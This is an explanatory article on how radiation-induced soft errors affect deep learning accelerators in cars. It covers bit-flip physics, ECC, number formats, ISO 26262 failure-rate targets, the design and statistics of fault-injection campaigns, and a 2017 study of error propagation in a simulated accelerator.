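# Soft errors in deep learning accelerators and automotive AI chips: what fault-injection studies have found

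## Soft errors, AI chips and safety targets

A soft error is a wrong value in a computer chip caused by a brief disturbance, usually a single particle of radiation, that doesn't damage the chip. Once the chip overwrites the value, the circuit works as it did before. The problem became widely known in the 1970s, when traces of radioactive material in chip packaging flipped bits in memory chips.

Deep learning accelerators are chips that perform a neural network's multiplications many at a time. They combine large memories with hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units, and in a car their output can determine whether the brakes come on. Most bit errors in such a chip have no noticeable effect, but a few can make a pedestrian disappear from the list of detected objects. Researchers estimate how many errors are harmful by deliberately causing them, in simulation or with a particle beam. These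 estimates matter to carmakers because ISO 26262, the standard for automotive electronics, sets targets for how often random hardware failures may lead to danger.

### How a particle flips a bit

Neutrons and alpha particles cause most soft errors at ground level. Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles, including fast neutrons. At sea level in New York, the usual reference point, about 14 of these neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour. A neutron has no charge and cannot disturb a circuit directly, but occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus in the chip and releases charged fragments that can. Alpha particles come from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging and can disturb a circuit directly because they are charged.

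A charged particle knocks electrons loose along its track through the silicon. If the track passes close to a transistor that is holding a voltage, the transistor collects some of this charge and the voltage shifts. Every memory cell has a critical charge, the smallest collected charge that will flip its stored bit. Engineers call a flip caused by a particle strike a single-event upset.

A particle strike on the logic between storage cells produces a single-event transient, a voltage pulse that may last a fraction of a nanosecond. The pulse causes an error only if it reaches a storage element with enough strength and while that element is sampling its input. Most pulses fade or arrive at the wrong time.

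Neutron flux increases by a factor of about 2.2 for every 1,000 metres of altitude, so a car in Denver, at 1,600 metres, is exposed to roughly 3.5 times as many neutrons as one at sea level. The upset rate in an aircraft can be more than 300 times the sea-level rate.

One might expect smaller transistors to be more fragile. A common approximation for the upset rate of one cell shows why they mostly are not:

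$$\text{rate} \propto F \times A \times e^{-Q_{crit}/Q_{coll}}$$

Here *F* is the flux of particles, *A* the sensitive area of the cell, *Q_crit* its critical charge and *Q_coll* a measure of how much charge the cell collects from a strike. Shrinking a transistor lowers the critical charge, which on its own would raise the rate. But it also reduces the sensitive area and the volume of silicon from which the cell gathers charge, and these two reductions have generally had the larger effect. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, a comparison of chip generations from 45 to 14 nanometres, shows the rate per bit falling, with a large drop when manufacturers replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, in which the conducting channel stands up from the wafer as a thin fin. The trend has reversed at least once, when the rate per bit rose between 7 and 5 nanometres. *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*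 (Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower rate at 3 nanometres than at 5.

A chip's total soft error rate is the rate per bit times the number of bits. If a new generation halves the rate per bit but has four times as many bits, the total doubles. *Characterization of Single Event Effects at Advanced FinFET Technology Nodes* (Xiong, 2022) describes roughly this pattern, in which individual cells have become less vulnerable but whole systems have become more so because they contain more components.

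### Passing errors and lasting defects

Soft errors differ from two other sources of wrong values, permanent and intermittent defects. A permanent defect comes from manufacturing or wear and, according to Design & Reuse's *Mitigating digital logic soft errors in the terrestrial environment*, can't be fixed without changing the silicon. Engineers often model it as a stuck-at fault, a wire fixed at 0 or 1. An intermittent defect is also physical damage or weakness, but it shows only under certain conditions, such as high temperature, low voltage or particular data. It can look like a soft error the first time, but a marginal circuit fails again in the same place, while the particles that cause soft errors strike at random. Much of the silent corruption that data-centre operators report comes from defective chips of this sort.

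It is hard to prove afterwards that a particle caused a failure, as an aviation case shows. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US accident investigator's records. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Airlines had to change the software, and in some cases the hardware, of a flight-control computer on about 6,000 aircraft.

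SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar monitoring centre, reports that Airbus tested the possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. Because no solar proton storm was under way that day, SIDC considers a cosmic ray the more plausible trigger. The official documents are less definite. The investigator's text lists the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's current order on the matter, lists only a "malfunction" of the computer and does not mention radiation. A strike remains the leading suspicion, and if it was the cause, the remedy changed what the computer does with a wrong value without reducing the number of strikes. What the hardware does with a wrong value is also a question for AI chips.

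### One multiplication through an accelerator

A neural network layer mostly computes long sums of products. Each product is a weight, a number fixed during training, times an activation, a number that the previous layer computed from the camera image. For example, a weight of 0.75 times an activation of 2 gives 1.5.

Both numbers start in DRAM, the large memory outside the accelerator. The accelerator copies them in blocks into an on-chip buffer made of SRAM, which is faster and smaller. From there they move into registers beside a MAC unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. These registers are made of flip-flops, which each store one bit and can take in a new one every clock cycle. The MAC unit computes the product, 1.5, and adds it to the sum in its accumulator, then does the same for the next pair, often hundreds or thousands of times. The finished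 sum goes through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result returns to the buffer as an input to the next layer. Throughout this process, control logic generates the addresses, counts the steps and controls each unit.

How far an error can spread depends on where along this route the bit flips. A wrong weight in DRAM affects every image until the weight is reloaded. A wrong weight in the buffer affects every product that uses that copy, and in an image-processing layer one weight can be used at thousands of positions. A wrong bit in the register that holds the product 1.5 affects one term of one sum. An error in the control logic can send a block of results to the wrong address or stop the chip.

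The standard defence is an error-correcting code, or ECC, which typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the memory reads the word back, it recomputes the checks. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the circuit corrects it. If two have flipped, the circuit can detect the error but not locate it. Three or more flips can defeat the code, which is why Xiong, in *Evaluation of Multi-Cell Upsets at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology Node*, draws attention to single particles that corrupt several neighbouring cells. Designers reduce that risk by placing neighbouring cells in different words.

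ECC usually covers DRAM and the larger on-chip memories, though practice varies from chip to chip. It usually leaves out the flip-flops scattered through the arithmetic and control circuits, because the hardware does not read them together as words. It also cannot detect a transient fault in the multiplier, because the buffer computes valid check bits for whatever product it receives from the MAC unit, even a wrong one.

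*Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021), which deals with chips that plan a robot's movements, notes that the overhead of complete protection grows with memory size, and that designers may drop the protection entirely if the overhead exceeds their area or power budget. It proposes protecting only the most vulnerable data.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

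The damage also depends on which bit of a number flips. FP32, the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. The value is

$$\pm\, 1.\text{mantissa} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - 127}$$

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises the exponent by 128 to 254, so the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, about 2.6 × 10³⁸, and will dominate any sum it enters. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes 0.75 to about 0.75000006, a smaller change than the rounding error that many networks routinely tolerate.

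The effect of a bit flip also depends on whether the bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An activation of 2 has a stored exponent of 128, so its highest exponent bit is already 1, and flipping that bit turns the number into zero. One missing term often does far less harm to a network's output than one enormous term. Trained weights are mostly small numbers whose highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit makes them enormous.

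Accelerators often use shorter formats to save memory and energy. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. Bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to 7. INT8 stores each value as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a shared scale factor. With a scale factor of 1/128, the whole number 96 stands for 0.75.

| Format | 0.75 after a flip in the most damaging bit | 0.75 after a flip in the lowest bit |
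|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 0.75000006 |
| Bfloat16 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 0.754 |
| FP16 | 49,152 | 0.7505 |
| INT8 | −0.25 | 0.758 |

A bit flip in a stored INT8 weight causes a mild error even in the worst case, because the format has no exponent. However, the accumulator that adds up INT8 products is usually 32 bits wide, and a flip in one of its high-order bits can still produce a very large error.

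### Four outcomes

Researchers determine a fault's effect by comparing the faulty run with a golden run, the same computation without the fault. If the outputs are identical, such as when a detector reports the same pedestrian with 91% confidence in both runs, the fault is masked. This can happen when the flipped bit is in a register that the chip is about to overwrite, or when ReLU turns both the correct and the wrong sum into zero.

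If the hardware detects the fault but cannot correct it, or if the program crashes or hangs, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). A DUE reduces availability, but the rest of the car has a chance to react. In silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and no error is reported. Some studies count even a drop in confidence from 91% to 90% as an SDC, while others count only larger changes. A critical SDC changes the decision itself, for example when the system misses a pedestrian or classifies one as a traffic sign.

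The golden run records the network's output without faults, which may itself be wrong, so a fault that happens to correct a misclassified image still counts as a silent data corruption (SDC). A critical SDC in one video frame does not necessarily change the car's motion, since the network may detect the pedestrian again in the next frame, a few hundredths of a second later.

### Failures in time

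Chip engineers express failure rates in FIT, failures in time. One FIT is one expected failure in a billion hours of operation. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* gives the usual formula for getting from particle strikes to failures:

$$FIT = \sum_i S_i \times SDC_i \times FIT_{raw}$$

A component's silent corruption rate is its size in megabits, multiplied by the raw upset rate per megabit and the share of upsets that end in silent corruption. Fault injection is used largely to measure that share, which is a vulnerability factor. To take illustrative round numbers, a 10-megabit buffer without ECC, with a raw rate of 100 FIT per megabit and a share of 1%, would have a silent corruption rate of 10 FIT. If the share were 0.1%, the rate would be 1 FIT.

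Ten FIT is one failure per 100 million hours. A car driven 500 hours a year would average one failure every 200,000 years, and a million such cars would average five a year. A million robotaxis, each on the road for 16 hours a day, would average about 58 a year because they run nearly twelve times as many hours.

ISO 26262 uses rates of this size as targets. Carmakers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The table gives the targets listed in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (Das and Taylor, 2016), along with the expected failures for 500 hours of driving a year.

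| Level | Target | Status | Failures a year at the limit, per million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | none | – | – |
| ASIL B | below 100 FIT | recommended | 50 |
| ASIL C | below 100 FIT | required | 50 |
| ASIL D | below 10 FIT | required | 5 |

*AURIX™ MCU*, a guide to the analysis by the chip maker Infineon, shows that the 2018 edition keeps these values as a possible source for deriving a target. The standard also permits a second method that examines each cause of failure separately.

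### A chip or a whole system?

Research papers often apply the 10 FIT figure to the chip. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi et al., 2024) states that the chipset's overall rate should stay below 10 FIT for ASIL D, and gives the accelerator a share proportional to its area, between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT.

ISO 26262 applies the 10 FIT target to a safety goal, which is a requirement on the vehicle's behaviour. Infineon describes the metric as an evaluation of how often random hardware failures violate "the considered safety goal". *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262*, a tutorial by Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan, engineers at NVIDIA and Synopsys, gives the example that the car must prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. The target therefore covers all hardware whose failure could violate the goal, from the sensors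 through the computer to the actuators, and it includes permanent failures as well as soft errors.

Das and Taylor work through the calculation for an electric power-steering system. The chip that drives the steering motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, which alone is nearly three times the ASIL D limit. But a separate check on the motor current detects 90% of the dangerous failures and cuts the power. The remaining 2.8 FIT counts directly against the goal of preventing unintended steering, and cases in which the check itself has failed add a further contribution.

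A 10 FIT limit for the chip alone is too generous because the chip must share that allowance with the rest of the system. It is also too strict if every SDC counts as a failure, since many wrong outputs never endanger anyone and other parts of the car may catch some of those that could. Chip makers usually design without knowing the vehicle, so, as Rich and colleagues explain, they have to state their assumptions about the surrounding system and leave the carmaker to check them. Comparing an accelerator's result in a fault-injection study with 10 FIT therefore does not show whether it meets ASIL D.

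## How a fault-injection campaign is designed

A fault-injection campaign compares thousands of faulty runs with a fault-free "golden" run to measure the share of faults that lead to a wrong output. Researchers must first choose the network and images, decide what a fault does and where it can occur, pick a level of hardware detail, set the number of injections and define what counts as a failure. After measuring the share, they can convert it into a failure rate.

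### Workload

The workload is the network, its number format and the images it processes, and all three affect the result. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, injected faults at different positions in the feature maps of ResNet18, an image classifier. Positions near the centre were usually more sensitive, probably because most objects in the test photographs are there. The same experiments showed that a network tolerates errors better when each layer has its own scale factor than when all layers share one fixed-point format. A campaign is hard to repeat if its report omits these settings.

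Whether a fault is injected into a weight or an activation determines how many images it affects. A flipped weight stays flipped from one image to the next, so Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) ran 10,000 test images for each faulty weight in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. A flipped activation lasts only while the network processes one image, so the researcher samples an image along with each fault.

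### Fault model and fault sites

The usual fault model flips one bit per run, because strikes are so rare compared with the length of a run that two in the same run hardly matter. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) makes other assumptions typical of such models. It excludes faults in memory, on the grounds that ECC or parity protects it, and faults in the control logic, because that logic takes up little of the processor's area. It also considers only faults that survive masking in the hardware and reach the software.

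The single-flip model also leaves out particles that flip several bits, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which multiple flips behaved much like single ones at program level. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) also use single flips in *TreeFI*, but only to compare sampling methods, and they do not claim that the model is realistic.

In hardware, a fault site is one bit in one clock cycle. A block with 100,000 flip-flops that runs for a million cycles has 100 billion sites. *Whose Fault Is It* (2016), a paper on fault analysis for ISO 26262, samples such sites as random pairs of a signal and a cycle. Uniform sampling makes sense because a particle is equally likely to hit any of a set of identical flip-flops at any moment.

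Software tools make it easy to sample faults unevenly by accident. If a tool picks a random layer and then a random value within it, a layer with 1,000 values receives as many faults as one with a million. Tools that sample from a list of values also ignore how long each value is stored. A value held in a buffer for 10,000 cycles is exposed to particles for 1,000 times as long as one held for ten.

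### Levels of injection

*A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for assessing resilience into four classes. Software simulation alters the network's numbers without modelling a chip. Hardware simulation runs the network on a model of the circuit. Platform-based injection introduces errors on a physical processor or an emulator, and radiation testing exposes the real device to particles. The survey grades the methods qualitatively.

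| Method | Cost | Closeness to reality | Control over the fault | Time per injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | low | low | high | low |
| Hardware simulation | low | medium to high | high | high |
| Platform-based | medium to high | low to medium | medium | low to medium |
| Radiation | high | very high | low | low |

Hardware simulation earns its "low" for cost because it needs no special equipment. The computing time can still be enormous.

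**Framework tensors.** PyTorch and TensorFlow, the common software frameworks for neural networks, hold weights and activations in arrays called tensors. The tools PyTorchFI and MRFI alter these arrays in PyTorch. MRFI attaches a function to a layer. When the layer finishes, PyTorch calls the function, which changes the chosen number and passes the array to the next layer. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) does the equivalent for TensorFlow by making duplicates of the program's operations that can inject faults.

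The method is very fast. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a GPU run took 86.8 seconds without a fault and 87.9 seconds with one. The method also works before a chip exists and can compare layers, number formats and whole networks. But it can inject faults only into the numbers the framework exposes. Framework tensors don't include partial sums, pipeline registers or address counters, and they don't show which products share one copy of a weight.

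**GPU instructions.** One level down, a tool alters the result of a single machine instruction while the program runs on a real GPU. *NVBitFI* (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, 2021) modifies the program as it runs, and only in the sections that the experiment targets. It doesn't need source code, so it can be used with the closed libraries that much GPU software relies on. Injection at this level captures errors in intermediate results that never appear in a framework tensor. But it still represents a hardware fault by its assumed effect on an instruction, so it can't directly represent a particle strike in the scheduler, which decides what runs when.

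**Microarchitecture.** A microarchitectural simulator models how a chip's caches, buffers, register files and pipelines change from cycle to cycle, but not the individual gates. It can flip a bit in a buffer and track every later use of the corrupted copy, or show that the chip overwrites the bit before using it. It cannot inject faults into storage elements that the model omits. Huang and colleagues estimate that hardware-level simulation in general takes tens to thousands of times as long as normal execution.

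A register-transfer-level (RTL) model contains the design's flip-flops, including those in the control logic, so an injector can target any of them in any cycle. But RTL simulation is slow: according to the survey by Ruospo and colleagues, a single inference of a small seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes. At that rate, 16,600 injections with one image each would occupy a single simulator for more than nine months. One of the surveyed methods cuts simulation time by more than 60% by overlapping the work of different layers, but RTL studies have mostly used small networks. They also need the design files, which chip makers rarely publish.

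A gate-level model describes the logic between flip-flops as individual gates. A researcher can inject a single-event transient into this logic and see whether it reaches a flip-flop. If the model includes signal delays, it can also show whether the pulse arrives while the flip-flop is capturing its input. Gate-level simulation takes longer than RTL simulation, so researchers often simulate one arithmetic unit this way and then inject the resulting error patterns into a faster, less detailed model.

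**FPGA emulation.** An FPGA is a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a configuration. Loaded with the accelerator's design, it runs the network in real circuitry and far faster than a simulator, but the design has to fit on the chip and fewer of its internal signals are visible. A bit flip in the FPGA's configuration memory changes the circuit itself until someone reloads the configuration, a fault that an accelerator with fixed wiring doesn't have. The survey also cites tests by Fibich, Obermaisser and Horauer on 26 FPGAs, in which results varied with the device and the temperature, so spreading one campaign over several boards may distort it.

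A beam test exposes the finished chip to a beam of real particles at many times the natural rate. It reaches structures that no public model describes, and the experimenter doesn't have to assume what a particle strike does. But the experimenter usually sees only the output and can't choose which bit is hit or when. Narrowing the target helps, as in one experiment in the survey where researchers irradiated only the memory chip that held the weights. They found single-bit upsets, but also stuck bits and errors in whole blocks, which a single-flip model leaves out.

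### How many injections

Testing every site is feasible only for small problems. Ruospo and colleagues injected every possible stuck-at fault into the weights of two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. Stuck-at faults are permanent, so the number of faults to test doesn't depend on when they are injected. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or 1, which gives 17,174,144 faults. Testing them all took about 37 days. Testing the 141 million faults in MobileNetV2 took about 54 days.

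Most campaigns inject a random sample instead. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, worked out how large the sample has to be:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \cdot \dfrac{N-1}{t^2 \, p\,(1-p)}}$$

- *n* is the number of faults to inject.
- *N* is the number of possible faults.
- *e* is the margin of error as a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01.
- *t* depends on the confidence level: 1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99% and 3.29 for 99.9%.
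- *p* is the true share of faults that end in the outcome of interest.

A 99% confidence level means that if researchers repeated the campaign many times, about 99% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

The share *p* is what the campaign sets out to measure, so nobody knows it in advance. The safe choice is 0.5, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) as large as possible. When *N* is very large, the formula shrinks to

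$$n \approx \frac{t^2 \, p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, this gives 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 16,600 injections. The exact figures are 16,625 for ResNet-20 and 16,639 for MobileNetV2, although MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults.

If 0.3% of faults are critical and a carmaker wants to estimate that share to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence, then *p* is 0.003 and *e* is 0.0003. The campaign needs 1.96² × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.0003², or about 128,000 injections.

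The second campaign is nearly eight times as large, even at a lower confidence level, because its margin is much tighter. Even a margin of one percentage point around a share of 0.3% allows anything from 0 to 1.3%. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a margin of five points around an estimate of 0.16% stretches from 0 to 5.16%. Any relative error in the share carries over to the FIT rate.

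The margin in the plan is a worst case, and researchers should recalculate it from the results. If the true share of critical faults is 0.3%, 16,600 injections should produce about 50 of them, and the 99% margin would be about 0.11 percentage points, more than a third of the share itself. For rare outcomes, the relative margin is roughly *t* divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A relative margin of 10% at 95% confidence therefore requires about 384 failures, regardless of the number of injections. This approximation doesn't work when no failures are observed. Zero failures in 1,000 injections is still compatible with a true share of about 0.3%.

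Researchers can also start with a small sample and use its result to decide how many more faults to inject. In one example of this iterative method, Ruospo and colleagues first injected 670 faults into ResNet-20 and found that 1.32% were critical, with a margin of error of 1.14 percentage points. They then put this estimate into the sample-size formula in place of 0.5 and calculated that 206 more faults would be enough for a one-point margin. The combined 876 injections met that target, giving 1.28% plus or minus 0.98 points, and the full campaign had found 1.16%. However, the interval still runs from 0.30% to 2.26%, a sevenfold range. For a margin of 0.1 points, the method needed about 70,000 injections on average, compared with 1.5 million when *p* is fixed at 0.5.

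A sample drawn from the whole network gives little information about its parts. Of the 16,625 injections in ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues calculate that achieving a margin of error of one percentage point takes 307,650 injections if it must hold for each layer, and 4.9 million if it must hold for each bit position in each layer. They cut the 4.9 million to 207,837 by estimating *p* for each bit position from how much a flip changes the weights.

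The formula also covers only the sampling of faults. If a campaign tests all 16,600 faults on the same ten images, the margin of error doesn't reflect how much the result might differ on other images.

### Sampling the faults that matter

Most flips in a 32-bit number are harmless, and a random campaign spends most of its time confirming this. TreeFI sorts the values in each layer into intervals within which a given bit flip changes a number by a similar amount. It puts more injections into intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. It then weights the failure share of each interval by how often values in that interval occur:

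$$\hat{p} = \sum_k W_k\,\hat{p}_k$$

Here *W_k* is the fraction of values in interval *k*, and *p̂_k* is the share of injections there that changed the network's decision. On the activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier, Bires and colleagues needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The earlier method based on bit-flip distance needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive result, but this margin is again absolute, so it has the same weakness for rare failures.

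Importance sampling takes the idea down to individual faults. It draws the faults that are likely to matter more often than chance would, and corrects for the uneven draw afterwards:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j}{q_j}\,x_j$$

In this estimate, *x_j* is 1 if injection *j* caused a failure and 0 if not, *u_j* is the probability of drawing that fault under uniform sampling, and *q_j* is the probability of drawing it under the sampling actually used.

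*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) calculates how strongly the network's output responds to each weight or activation and to each of its bits, and uses the result to set the odds of picking each fault. Up to 59.4% of the faults it picked were critical, a level it reached in fewer than 100 injections. This share was up to 15 times that of random sampling. The researchers call it precision, a measure of how well the tool finds critical faults.

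When a sampler favors critical fault sites, the share of its injections that are critical overstates the probability that a random fault is critical. Suppose that a network has a million fault sites, of which 3,000 are critical. A random fault is then critical 0.3% of the time, but a sampler that draws each critical site 200 times as often as uniform sampling does will hit a critical fault in 60% of its injections. Dividing each hit by 200 corrects for the oversampling and recovers the 0.3%. Colucci and colleagues report the uncorrected share, which suits their purpose of finding faults to train the network against.

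BinFI uses binary search to find critical bits. This works because most operations in a neural network are roughly monotonic, meaning that a larger input error produces an output error at least as large. Within one number, the tool takes the bits that are 0 and flips one in the middle. If the decision changes, all higher 0 bits should be critical too. If it doesn't, all lower ones should be safe. The tool halves the remaining range and repeats, then does the same for the bits that are 1. Searching 16 candidate bits takes at most five tests.

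Chen and colleagues tested BinFI on eight machine-learning programs. It found 99.56% of the critical bits with about 20% of the work of testing every bit, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were critical. Colucci and colleagues list the second figure as 78% in their comparison, so the two tools' scores are hard to compare. BinFI missed a few critical bits because some operations are not quite monotonic.

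A list of critical bits helps designers decide what to protect, but it doesn't give a failure rate. That depends partly on the total number of bits, since 500 critical bits are 5% of 10,000 but only 0.005% of ten million. BinFI classifies nearly every bit, so it can also estimate the overall share of faults that cause silent data corruption. A search that stops once it has found enough damaging faults doesn't provide that share. Converting the share into failures per hour also requires the number of hardware bits and the rate at which particles flip them.

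### What counts as a failure

The choice of outcome test can affect the results as much as the choice of hardware model. When Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11, another image classifier, the error spread until nearly every value in the last layers differed from the golden run. But accuracy over 10,000 images fell only from 76.49% to 76.34% when the bit was in a weight, and did not fall at all when it was in an activation. A test that counts any changed value as an SDC would include almost all of these runs.

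Even studies that judge a fault by the network's final decision define failure differently. Bires and colleagues count a failure when the top-ranked label changes from the golden run. Colucci and colleagues set thresholds for the loss of accuracy over the whole test set, such as five percentage points. Suppose a faulty weight changes the label on 100 of 10,000 images, all of them correct before. The label test gives a failure share of 1% for that fault, but the five-point threshold gives zero because accuracy falls by only one point. For a driving system, the severity of the fault may depend on whether the 100 images contain pedestrians.

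Researchers need a time limit for each run so that they can stop a hung run and record it as a DUE. Tools that change only tensor values rarely cause crashes or hangs, so a low DUE count from such a tool is weak evidence that the hardware seldom crashes.

### From a share to a failure rate

Once each structure has a vulnerability factor, the earlier FIT formula gives the failure rate. It multiplies each structure's number of bits by the raw rate per bit and the vulnerability factor, then adds the results for all structures. Raw rates come from manufacturers' data or beam tests of the same memory or flip-flop design.

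Take an invented accelerator with a raw rate of 0.0001 FIT per bit throughout, or 100 FIT per million bits, and no ECC.

| Structure | Bits | Raw upsets (FIT) | Vulnerability factor | Critical SDCs (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight buffer | 16,000,000 | 1,600 | 0.5% | 8.0 |
| Activation buffer | 8,000,000 | 800 | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Arithmetic flip-flops | 400,000 | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Control flip-flops | 20,000 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
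| Total | 24,420,000 | 2,442 | – | 10.2 |

The buffers contribute most of the total FIT rate because they hold most of the bits. If ECC corrected every upset in them, the total would fall to the 0.6 FIT that comes from flip-flops. Control logic would then cause a third of the critical errors, though it holds less than 5% of the remaining bits. A campaign that injected faults into framework tensors would have missed those errors.

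Sampling error in these percentages also affects the total. If researchers knew the activation buffer's 0.2% only to within one percentage point, its contribution could be anything from 0 to 9.6 FIT.

The vulnerability factor must also cover the same upsets as the raw rate. The raw rate includes every flip in the buffer, even in space that holds nothing useful at the time, while a software tool injects faults only into values that the network uses. If the buffer is half empty on average, the vulnerability factor measured with the tool is about twice as high as it should be for this formula. BinFI's fault model creates the same mismatch because it leaves out faults that the hardware has already masked. Transients in the logic between flip-flops need a separate term because they start in gates, which the count of stored bits doesn't include.

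## A simulated accelerator, 2017: which bits and layers matter

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator to test the then-common view that neural networks, which cope well with noisy inputs, would also cope with soft errors. Many later studies follow the design of their paper, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. The team, mainly from the University of British Columbia and NVIDIA, looked back on the work in a 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*.

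### The experiment

The researchers had no RTL model of an accelerator, so they adapted Tiny-CNN, a neural network simulator written in C++, and matched each line of its code to the hardware that would execute it. They modeled the buffers on those of Eyeriss, a published research chip. Eyeriss has a grid of processing engines, each with a MAC unit and separate small memories for weights, activations and partial sums. A larger global buffer supplies the whole grid.

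They flipped bits in these buffers and in the datapath latches, which hold one bit each inside the arithmetic units.

Four image classifiers ran on the simulator. ConvNet has five layers and sorts small pictures into 10 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet, with eight layers each, and NiN, with twelve, choose among 1,000 classes. Each latch or buffer type received 3,000 random flips, one per run, and the team counted four kinds of SDC:

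- **SDC-1:** the top label differs from the golden run.
- **SDC-5:** the new top label is not even among the golden run's top five.
- **SDC-10% and SDC-20%:** confidence in the top label changes by more than 10% or 20%.

The choice of SDC definition made little difference for the 1,000-class networks, because an error large enough to change the label usually produced one ranked far down the original list, with a very different confidence score. The choice mattered more for ConvNet, which has only ten classes. Its new label was often still in the original top five, while its confidence scores shifted easily. Most of the results use SDC-1.

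### Bits and number formats

In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the label, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0 because most correct values are close to zero. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, give the general rule. Flipping exponent bit *p*, counted from zero at the low end, turns a value *x* into

$$x' = 2^{\pm 2^p}\,x$$

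A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number, so the error can't exceed the original value. Even flipping all the mantissa bits changes a number by less than its own size.

Li and colleagues also tested three fixed-point formats, which have no exponent and reserve a set number of bits for the whole-number part. Only flips in the whole-number bits mattered. The table gives the estimated SDC rate of the datapath latches in FIT and the largest value each format can hold. The sixth format in the study was 64-bit floating point.

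| Format | Largest value | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| FP16 | 65,504 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 32-bit fixed, 21 integer bits | 2.1 million | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 32-bit fixed, 5 integer bits | 32 | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit fixed, 5 integer bits | 32 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

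In AlexNet, a bit flip changed the label 7.19% of the time when the number format had 21 integer bits, 240 times as often as when it had five. The retrospective gives the ratio as 260 and describes both formats as floating-point, but the original paper shows that they are fixed-point.

Li and colleagues conclude that a network should use a format with just enough range. But range can't be the whole explanation, because FP32 reaches 10³⁸ and still did better than the wide fixed-point format, which stops at two million. The number of dangerous bits also matters. In a typical FP32 value, only the top exponent bit can produce an enormous number, whereas the wide fixed-point format has eleven bits that are each worth more than 1,000, and AlexNet's correct activations never exceed about 700.

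The narrow formats can also cut off correct values. AlexNet's first-layer values run from −692 to 663, but a format with five integer bits cuts off anything beyond ±32. The paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy in each format, so it's unclear how much of this resilience a designer could use.

Later work mostly supports the ranking. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports injecting faults into language models running in FP16. Li also led the 2017 study. On one set of yes-or-no questions, flips in the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. The paper ranks quantised integers as the most robust, followed by FP16, FP32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

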